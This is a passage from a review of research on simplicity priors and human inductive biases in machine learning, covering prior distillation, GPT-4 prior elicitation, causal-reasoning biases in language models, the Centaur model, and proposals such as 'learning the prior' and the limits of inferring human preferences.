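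They tested the distilled network on 56 languages that had not been used in this process. To reach a given score, it needed about as many examples as the Bayesian model, while a standard network needed about ten times as many. The distilled network took at most two and a half minutes per language, compared with up to seven days for the Bayesian model. Unlike the Bayesian model, it could also learn from 8.5 million words of English that parents had spoken to children, and it handled some aspects of grammar, such as recursion, better than a standard network.

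The two networks had the same design and training procedure, so the comparison shows that the new starting weights reduce the data needed for learning. It does not show that the preference for simple rules was responsible, because it lacks a third copy of the network with a different bias.

### Is the benefit due to simplicity?

In *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) tested whether meta-learning transfers a prior to neural networks. They created 5,000 formal languages whose descriptions ranged evenly from short (simple) to long (complex). They meta-trained some networks mostly on simple languages and others mostly on complex ones. If meta-learning transfers a prior, the second group should have acquired a bias toward complex languages and done worse on new languages. Both groups did equally well, and much better than networks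 without meta-training.

The researchers trained other networks on a single language each. Training on a language that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise hardly helped. But training only on strings such as abc, aabbcc and aaabbbccc, which require counting, helped at least as much as training on all 5,000 languages. The researchers concluded that the networks had learned a reusable mechanism, probably a counter. A similar network that can't keep an exact count gained nothing from the same training.

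These results are strong evidence that the preference for short descriptions was not responsible, at least for formal languages. The counter explanation is less certain, because the researchers did not look for counters inside the networks, and several of their test languages needed counting, which favoured networks that had practised it. Still, their explanation resembles the growing grammar for the magic eggs, in which a learner who has stored a useful piece can more easily reach rules that use it. The researchers calculated description lengths with a grammar in which a counter was not a stored piece, so those lengths may not have measured what was simple for these networks.

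Another dispute is whether the distilled network has a prior at all. In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, Well and colleagues (2026) argue that McCoy and Griffiths only gave it a good starting point. A Bayesian learner weighs the prior against the data no matter how long it computes. The distilled network minimises its prediction error on the training strings, which does not favour simple rules. With 10 or 100 training strings, McCoy and Griffiths had stopped training after 6 to 15 passes through them. When Well and colleagues continued for 55 passes, errors on new strings gradually rose, most clearly for languages with a large variety of strings.

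They also criticised the test for considering only the 25 most frequent strings. For the language AB, AABB, AAABBB and so on, they checked whether the network correctly predicted when a string should end. The table shows the largest number of As for which it did.

| Training strings | Most As in training | Score on frequent strings | Most As with the right ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | .68 | 51 |
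| 100 | 9 | .84 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 1 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 1 | 42 |
| 100,000 | 37 | 1 | 45 |

The Bayesian model finds the exact rule from 1,000 strings, so it can handle any number of As. The network's failures are rare in practice, because each additional A has a probability of 2/3 in this language and only about one string in five million has more than 38. The top row is also notable, since the network saw at most 4 As in training but reached 51 in the test. One would expect this if its starting weights already contained an approximate counter and further training did not make it exact.

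How much these failures matter depends on what the prior is for. The method works for learning common strings from few examples, but it falls short of the Bayesian model at learning the correct rule. If the network is meant to model people, its failure on long strings may not be a flaw, because people also lose track of deeply nested sentences, as Griffiths and colleagues note.

### Descriptions and programs as sources of human bias

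Another approach takes the bias from people's descriptions. In *Using Natural Language and Program Abstractions to Instill Human Inductive Biases* (2022), Kumar and colleagues trained artificial agents, alongside their main task, to match representations of either human descriptions or computer programs. Both led the agents towards human-like biases. Programs worked better when they could draw on a library of reusable parts, such as lines and shapes, that made the programs shorter.

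The library's advantage agrees with the evidence from people. A preference for short programs is not enough to produce human-like generalisation if the basic operations are unlike the concepts people use. The researchers caution that they have not yet shown how well the approach works in larger and more natural settings.

*Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) describes a model that states its hypotheses in ordinary English and translates them into programs to check them against the data. A program's prior is

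P(program) = Σ P(sentence) × P(program | sentence)

where the sum covers all the sentences that could describe it. A program can therefore be long and still have a high prior if people have a natural way to say it. The researchers fitted this prior directly to human judgments, so it belongs partly with systems trained to copy people's answers.

### Priors elicited from GPT-4

Large language models learn from so much human writing that they might acquire human priors without any special method. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, tested this with GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, as every learner in a chain. To find its prior for men's lifespans, they gave it a man's current age and asked how long he would live. If it answered 78, the next prompt gave an age drawn at random between 1 and 78. They ran 100 chains of 12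 steps for each topic, and the model's weights stayed fixed.

One topic was the strength of causes, for which the researchers used the same story about genes and proteins that Yeung and Griffiths had used with people. The resulting priors looked much like the human ones, but the researchers had to compare them by eye because they had the human data only as published figures. They also tested which prior best explained GPT-4's judgments about other counts. For proteins that turn genes on, the elicited prior correlated with the judgments at .86, compared with .85 for a uniform prior and .79 for the sparse and strong prior. For proteins that turn genes off, the correlations were .79, .72 and .68, in the same order.

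The sparse and strong prior, which favors few causes, did worst, as it had when Yeung and Griffiths tested people's judgments about proteins that turn genes on. But the prior elicited from GPT-4 fitted its judgments less well than the human prior had fitted people's. On a scale of 0 to 100, the elicited prior's average errors were about 19 and 27 for the two kinds of protein, while the human prior's was 13.5 for both. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different sets of counts. The gap suggests that either GPT-4 weighed evidence differently from the assumed Bayesian learner or the elicitation did not capture its whole prior.

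In a chain about coins, GPT-4 estimated a coin's chance of heads from ten tosses, then repeatedly made a new estimate from ten tosses simulated using its last one. Its estimates clustered near 0% and 100%, as people's do. As in the human chains about proteins, a respondent who only repeated the observed rate could get stuck at these extremes, so this clustering need not reflect an expectation that coins are heavily biased.

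Even a close match could also reflect GPT-4's training text, which probably contained many facts about lifespans and films, and perhaps descriptions of the human experiments. The match gives some reason to think people could predict GPT-4's answers, but Zhu and Griffiths did not ask them to. Developers have also changed how they train models since GPT-4, so newer models would need their own tests.

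### Is parsimony a good standard for science?

One way to judge the human preference for simplicity is by its results in science. Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* that preferring simpler models should not be a universal rule. The 15 authors include Lombrozo and Shiffrin, whose experiments found this preference in ordinary people.

Parsimony by components means having few causes or variables, while parsimony by constraints means being able to fit few patterns of data. A theory can have one without the other; quantum electrodynamics has many theoretical components, but its predictions are so precise that almost any other result would contradict it. People show both preferences, counting causes when they explain a disease and penalising flexibility when they judge frogs or dots. An argument for one preference does not automatically support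 the other.

Parsimony helps prediction when its assumptions are correct. If most untested drugs do nothing, it is reasonable to start by assuming that a new one has no effect. Aspirin affects the body in several ways, so assuming that it has no side effects would probably be a mistake, although that assumption is equally simple. Models that leave out important variables can also misdirect later research. In a simulation by Dubova and others, scientists who chose experiments at random learned better models of the world than those who chose experiments using their current, faulty models.

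Their most surprising evidence against counting parameters is double descent, in which a model's errors on new data first rise and then fall again as it gains parameters. In their example, the data come from a curve of degree 3. A fitted curve of degree 20 predicts badly, but one of degree 1,000 predicts about as well as one of degree 3.

This example can be reconciled with a preference for simplicity, because many curves of degree 1,000 pass through the same points and the fitting procedure selects a smooth one. Dubova and colleagues acknowledge such hidden constraints and suggest judging the parsimony of the whole modelling process. Mingard and colleagues' networks similarly have many more weights than examples but a prior that favours simple functions. Double descent is therefore stronger evidence against measuring simplicity by counting parameters than against preferring simple functions.

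The argument about wrong assumptions is harder to answer because it applies to any measure of simplicity. Dubova and colleagues recommend using complex models to discover structure and then compressing them into simpler ones. Psychologists did this with about 40 million decisions people made about moral dilemmas, using a complex machine-learning model to improve a simpler theory. If they had applied a simplicity prior from the beginning, it might have hidden the patterns they used to improve the theory.

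People may also prefer simple models partly because of their own limits. Models with few parts are often easier for people to remember, explain and use. An AI system with far more memory would benefit less from this ease. It might still have a reason to present its conclusions simply, so that people can follow and predict them, but it could do that after considering complex hypotheses.

### Forecasting against professionals

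Forecasting contests test accuracy directly, because every question eventually has an answer. The forecasting platform Metaculus has run contests between professional forecasters and bots.

If the best bots matched professional forecasters, we could no longer assume that human judgment is the upper limit on accuracy. The participants in the experiments on simplicity are a weaker standard than professional forecasters, because most were students or online volunteers who were not selected for accuracy.

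A tie between the bots and the professionals would not show that the bots had better priors, or even different ones. A forecast also depends on what information the forecaster finds and how they weigh it, and two teams can make different mistakes and earn the same score. Researchers could separate these factors by asking both teams for probabilities before giving them the same evidence. They could then start the bots from the professionals' probabilities and score the new forecasts once the answers were known. Better forecasts would give researchers an accuracy-based reason to copy the human priors, which resemblance to human judgment alone can't provide.

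## Training AI systems to imitate human judgment

Developers can also use human judgment without choosing a prior, by training a system to reproduce people's answers. Each answer depends on the person's prior, any evidence they overlooked, and some random error, and the system learns the combination.

### What an imitator copies

For example, suppose everyone judging Lombrozo's alien diseases has the fitted prior of 4 to 1 for the single disease and matches probabilities. They would then choose the single disease 67% of the time when two diseases are actually twice as probable.

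A system that matches these rates is right 44% of the time (.67 × .33 + .33 × .67). One that always gives the answer most people give is right 33% of the time, and one that ignores people's answers and always gives the more probable answer is right 67% of the time. The table repeats the calculation for other odds.

| Probability of one disease : two | People choosing one | Matching people's rates | Always the majority answer | Following the probabilities |
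|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 : 1 | 98% | 92% | 94% | 94% |
| 1 : 2 | 67% | 44% | 33% | 67% |
| 1 : 10 | 29% | 68% | 91% | 91% |

A system that always gives the majority's answer removes the random error in people's judgments, which helps when most people are right. But when a single disease is less probable than a pair of diseases and more than a quarter as probable, the bias toward simpler explanations leads most people to choose the single disease wrongly. The system then does worse than one that reproduces the variation in people's answers.

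The same answers can also come from different causes. Suppose half of the people always choose the single disease and the rest match the frequencies. At odds of 1 to 2, 67% again choose the single disease. At 1 to 10, this mixed group would choose it 55% of the time, compared with 29% if everyone had the 4 to 1 prior. People actually chose it 39% of the time. A system trained only at 1 to 2 cannot learn from its data which pattern to follow at 1 to 10.

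### Do language models share adults' causal bias?

Large language models already partly imitate people, because developers first train them to predict text that people wrote. In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the models share adults' expectation that a single cause is enough. They turned the blicket machine into a text game with four or eight objects, two of them blickets. In some games either blicket could start the machine alone, and in others the machine needed both. The models could add or remove objects up to 32 times before naming the blickets. Across model families and prompts, the models did worse when the machine needed both.

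The rule that requires both blickets is no harder in principle. If one blicket is enough, testing each of the four objects alone identifies the blickets in four tests. If the machine needs both, four tests that each leave out a different object also identify them, because the machine fails only when a blicket is missing. A program that always chose the most informative action solved both versions perfectly, in a similar number of steps.

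Poor testing explains part of the models' difficulty. When GX-Chen and colleagues gave the models the ideal program's test results, the models did better on the harder rule, but GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, still did worse on it than on the easier one. In a version of the experiment by Lucas and colleagues, most models answered like adults. After evidence that the machine needed a combination, they still tended to interpret ambiguous new cases as if one blicket were enough, while four-year-olds did not.

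Human text is a plausible source of this bias, but the researchers only speculate about it. Testing the idea would require changing how causes combine in the training text and seeing whether the bias changes. Later results also show that the bias varies greatly between models. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave 102 adults and six models a similar task with four objects. The table shows how often they identified both the right objects and the right rule.

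| Learner | Machine needs both | One is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 67% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 100% |
| GPT-5 mini | 63% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 79% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 33% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 25% | 75% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 4% | 46% |

All of them did worse when the machine needed both blickets, but GPT-5 did better than the average adult. Each model had only 24 trials per rule, so small differences mean little. The general pattern may result partly from search strategy as well as priors, since people usually began by testing single objects, which is a good strategy only if one blicket is enough.

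Models don't reproduce every human bias. Suppose an effect has only two possible causes, each present half the time and each producing the effect 80% of the time when present. If the effect occurs, the probability that the second cause is present is 100% when the first is absent and 55% when the first is present. People usually adjust too little, by about 10 percentage points in the tasks used in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026). Most of the models tested there adjusted much more. The human answers may be partly reasonable, because people seemed to allow for causes that the story did not mention. The comparison covered more than 20 models and 11 such tasks, so it is fairly broad evidence that training on human text does not by itself reproduce human judgment.

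### Centaur, a model trained on people's choices

Training on experimental data is a more direct form of imitation. In 2025, Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced Centaur, a version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They described 160 psychology experiments in words and trained the model to predict over 10 million choices that about 60,000 people made in them. The data included experiments on Shepard's six types of category.

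Centaur assigned a typical probability of about 64% to the choices made by people whose data was held out of training, compared with 56% for the original Llama and 57% for specialised psychological models. It also predicted choices better than Llama in experiments with a new story, an extra option or a new topic.

A model can imitate people well without answering well, as one test of Centaur shows. In an earlier study, participants had predicted other people's moves in economic games more accurately than an artificial agent's. Centaur had the same weakness, with 64% accuracy for human moves and 35% for the agent's. Binz and colleagues reasonably counted this as a success because they wanted a model of people, but it would be a fault in a system meant to give correct forecasts.

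Critics doubt that Centaur behaves like a person when it has no human choices to follow. Suppose someone chooses the left option 55 times, notices that the rewards have changed, and then chooses the right option 45 times. A program that always predicts a repeat of the previous choice gets 98 of the last 99 choices right, but it never switches when it plays alone. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, let Centaur play a similar game by itself, and in some runs it never adapted to the change.

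In a second game, people explore more when they have more choices left. Centaur did not show this pattern when Namazova and colleagues ran it alone, although Binz and colleagues had reported human-like rewards and exploration in the same game. The two teams looked at different statistics, so both results could be correct. On a card-sorting test not in its training data, Centaur made far more errors than people, often by sticking to a rule after it had changed.

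Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, found that Centaur could predict people's choices without a description of the task. They took the four tasks on which it had done best and replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time. Centaur should have stopped predicting people's choices, but it still did better than the specialised models on all four tasks. On two of them, it did so even when the researchers removed everything except the previous choices. Its predictions did get worse without the proper instructions, so it had made some use of them. But much of its success may come from picking up people's habits, such as repeating or alternating answers.

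Another critique, *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), disputes the inference from similar behaviour to similar mental processes. University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Bowers and his colleagues found Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times to differ considerably from people's. The results of Namazova and colleagues and of Liu and Ding matter most for someone who wants a system with human priors, because they suggest that a system can predict people's answers in familiar experiments without generalising as people would elsewhere.

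### Letting people supply the prior

In *Better priors as a safety problem* (2020), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that fitting a neural network to data implicitly uses the wrong prior, so the network needs more data and may generalise in ways that people would not endorse. He considered this a particular problem for safety, even though safe and unsafe systems would both use neural networks. He proposed a remedy called learning the prior, in which people judge which hypotheses are plausible and machines search for the ones that fit the data.

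In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, Beth Barnes explains a simplified version with photographs of dogs. Every husky in the labelled photographs is standing on snow, but some in the new photographs are on grass. A network might learn that white pixels at the bottom of a picture mean "husky", which works on the labelled photographs but fails on the new ones. People would find it more plausible that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf.

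In Barnes's scheme, a hypothesis is a text, z, with instructions for labelling the photographs. A computer searches for the text with the highest value of

log prior(z) + Σ log P(label | photograph, z)

The first term measures how plausible people find the instructions. The second adds up how probable each known label seems to someone who accepts those instructions. People can't judge every possible set of instructions, so they compare some pairs, and networks learn to predict their judgments. People then use the highest-scoring instructions to label a sample of the new photographs, and another network learns to label the rest. Each network works only on the kind of material it was trained on, so human judgment, rather than the network's bias, determines how labeling generalizes from photographs with snow to photographs with grass.

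The formula is Bayes' rule in logarithms, so the human prior matters most when several hypotheses fit about equally well. Suppose people favour the wolf-like description over the snow rule by 100 to 1. If that description gives each of 100 correct labels a probability of .90 and the snow rule gives each .95, the data favour the snow rule by about 220 to 1, which makes it about twice as probable overall. A shortcut that fits the labels slightly better can therefore outweigh a strong and sensible human prior, unless the data include enough huskies without snow.

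Some findings about people support this division of labour. Pazzani's students used what they knew about strength and rubber to find a rule that counting features would not have favoured, and the scheme relies on people for this kind of knowledge. People are often weaker at searching for rules. Most people who began with the hard magic eggs never found the short rule, but they might have recognised it if a machine had shown it to them. In the scheme, people would also give priors and likelihoods separately and a computer would multiply them, so people's errors in combining the two would no longer matter.

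Errors in the separate judgments would remain. Adults who expect a single cause to be enough would give a low prior to instructions that require a combination. People might also assume without evidence that complex hypotheses fit better, as they did in the elf study. People who ignore absent causes would misjudge how plausible some hypotheses are. A powerful search could then find the hypotheses that benefit most from these mistakes.

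Barnes calls the idea a research proposal and lists several obstacles. Text may be a poor way to convey what a network has learned about images or protein folding, and searching through long texts efficiently is hard. One alternative is to give people a neural network with notes on what its parts detect, but the notes could be wrong. For example, a snow detector could be mislabeled as a husky detector. The hope is that people would notice that it ignores ears, tail and fur, and find the label implausible. People might also need AI assistants to help them read a hypothesis long enough to fill a library.

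Later discussion has not settled whether these obstacles are fatal. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a post from 2022, treats the idea as an instructive exercise and does not judge it as a complete plan. In a reply to the post, Geoffrey Irving, another AI safety researcher, mentioned restricting a system to act only on knowledge that people can interpret. That would make the system easier to check but would also rule out any useful knowledge that people could not interpret.

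### Goals and errors can look alike

Some developers hope to build AI systems that infer people's goals from their behaviour and pursue those goals without copying their mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone is not enough to tell goals from mistakes, and argued that a simplicity prior does not help.

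They describe a person by a goal and a planner, which turns the goal into behaviour and includes any biases. Suppose a student always chooses a single disease, even when a pair of diseases is more probable. At least four combinations of goal and planner fit this behaviour.

| Goal | Planner |
|---|---|
| Choose the true explanation | Overrates single causes |
| Choose the explanation with fewest causes | Makes no mistakes |
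| None | Chooses the single disease whatever the goal |
| Choose a false explanation | Uses the first planner, but aims for the opposite of the goal |

More observations of the same student would not help, because all four descriptions predict the same choices. The same problem arises for any behaviour, because there is always a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the goal is. This is true even if the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume.

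When several explanations fit a person's behaviour equally well, a simplicity prior favours a trivial one over an accurate account of their goals and biases. A goal and a planner together determine the behaviour, so describing them takes at least about as many bits as describing the behaviour. "This person wants to do exactly what they do, and does it" adds only a few bits to that minimum. An accurate account has to add many more, because it includes details such as why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

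If the behaviour takes 1,000 bits to describe, for example, the trivial account might take 1,010 and the accurate one 1,100. A simplicity prior would then favour the trivial account by 2^90 to 1. Reversing both the goal and the planner changes the description length very little, so the prior also can't reliably distinguish what a person wants from what they want to avoid.

This second part of the argument is less certain than the first, because a description language could make the accurate account very short. The claim that the account is long in every reasonable language is a conjecture. The evidence is that people's biases are numerous and specific, and that nobody has found a simple method for separating them from goals. Measures that also count computing time don't remove the problem.

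One reply is that people judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. Developers could build such assumptions into a system. On the podcast AXRP (2020), the AI researcher Rohin Shah described training a neural network to infer a goal and a planner together from simulated human behaviour. His host objected that this seemed impossible, for the reason just given. It becomes possible if the system starts with the assumption that people are roughly rational and then learns how they depart from rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this approach promising.

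Another reply is to look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who stays in a poker hand against Bob. She may want to win his money and think her cards are better, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think his cards are better. If her reasoning uses only the cards, she probably wants the money, and if it uses only Bob's confident manner, she probably wants to lose. But an observer would also need assumptions to identify which of her brain activity represents the cards.

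Developers can more easily tell people's mistakes from their goals when the questions are factual. If people judge which explanation is more likely and the frequencies are known, developers can count the mistakes without inferring any goals. This is harder when people are asked which explanations they find satisfying. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo found that participants still found simpler explanations more satisfying when they were given the probabilities. This could be a bias, or people could value explanations that are easy to remember and use, in which case a system that corrected for the preference might remove something they want.

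### Improving the answers that systems copy

If developers know how strong a bias is, they can correct for it. In the first example, 67% of people chose the single disease, which gives odds of 2 to 1. Dividing by the prior of 4 gives the correct odds of 1 to 2. But the same correction can increase the error when conditions change. When Lombrozo told people how many aliens had both of the other diseases, only 17% chose the single disease, although its probability was 40%. Dividing those odds by 4 would reduce the 17% to 5%.

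GX-Chen and colleagues used a different correction for language models. They had a model list distinct hypotheses about the machine, gave them equal weight and told the model to choose tests that would eliminate as many as possible. With enough hypotheses on the list, the models did as well when the machine needed both blickets as when one was enough. This works because the tests can show which hypothesis is right. When the evidence stays ambiguous, equal weights can be worse than the original bias. For example, if nine out of ten machines need only one blicket, the correct odds are 9 to 1 rather than even.

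Developers can instead change how they ask, for example by supplying a number that people find hard to work out, as Lombrozo did. In an experiment by Samiei and colleagues, adults who ran their own tests on a machine that needed both objects identified them 69% of the time, compared with 45% for adults who watched the same tests. Both groups had the same evidence, so the difference must come from how they used it.

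More involvement does not always help. A third group proposed their own tests but saw the results of someone else's, and only 12% identified the right objects. They may have confused the results with those of the tests they had proposed. Developers therefore need to try a method on questions with known answers before using it to collect training data.

The most demanding approach is to imitate only considered judgments, which people make after they have had time, evidence and counterarguments. This should reduce careless mistakes, but people still preferred a single fault in the museum clocks after looking more closely at every combination, and explaining an event can distort people's memory of frequencies.

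Considered judgments also depend on which arguments people hear. In a 1974 study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people break a standard rule of rational choice. Participants disagreed about what was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. Developers would have to decide when someone has heard enough arguments, and they couldn't determine this from experiments on simplicity.

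Careful answers are also expensive, so developers might train a system on many quick answers and a few careful ones. That could work at first, because the two kinds usually agree. But as the system gets better at predicting quick answers, it will also learn the mistakes that people make only when they hurry.

For factual questions, changing how developers ask has the best evidence, because experimenters have varied the conditions and measured the results. Correcting for a bias takes fewer resources but is reliable only under conditions like those in which the bias was measured. For questions about values, there may be no correct answers to check against, so considered judgments are the most plausible target, even though they are unstable.

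Researchers could compare the approaches by training separate copies of one system on quick answers, corrected answers, answers collected under better conditions, and considered answers. They would then test each copy on a new kind of factual question. To measure how much accuracy each form of imitation loses, they would train another copy directly on the correct answers.
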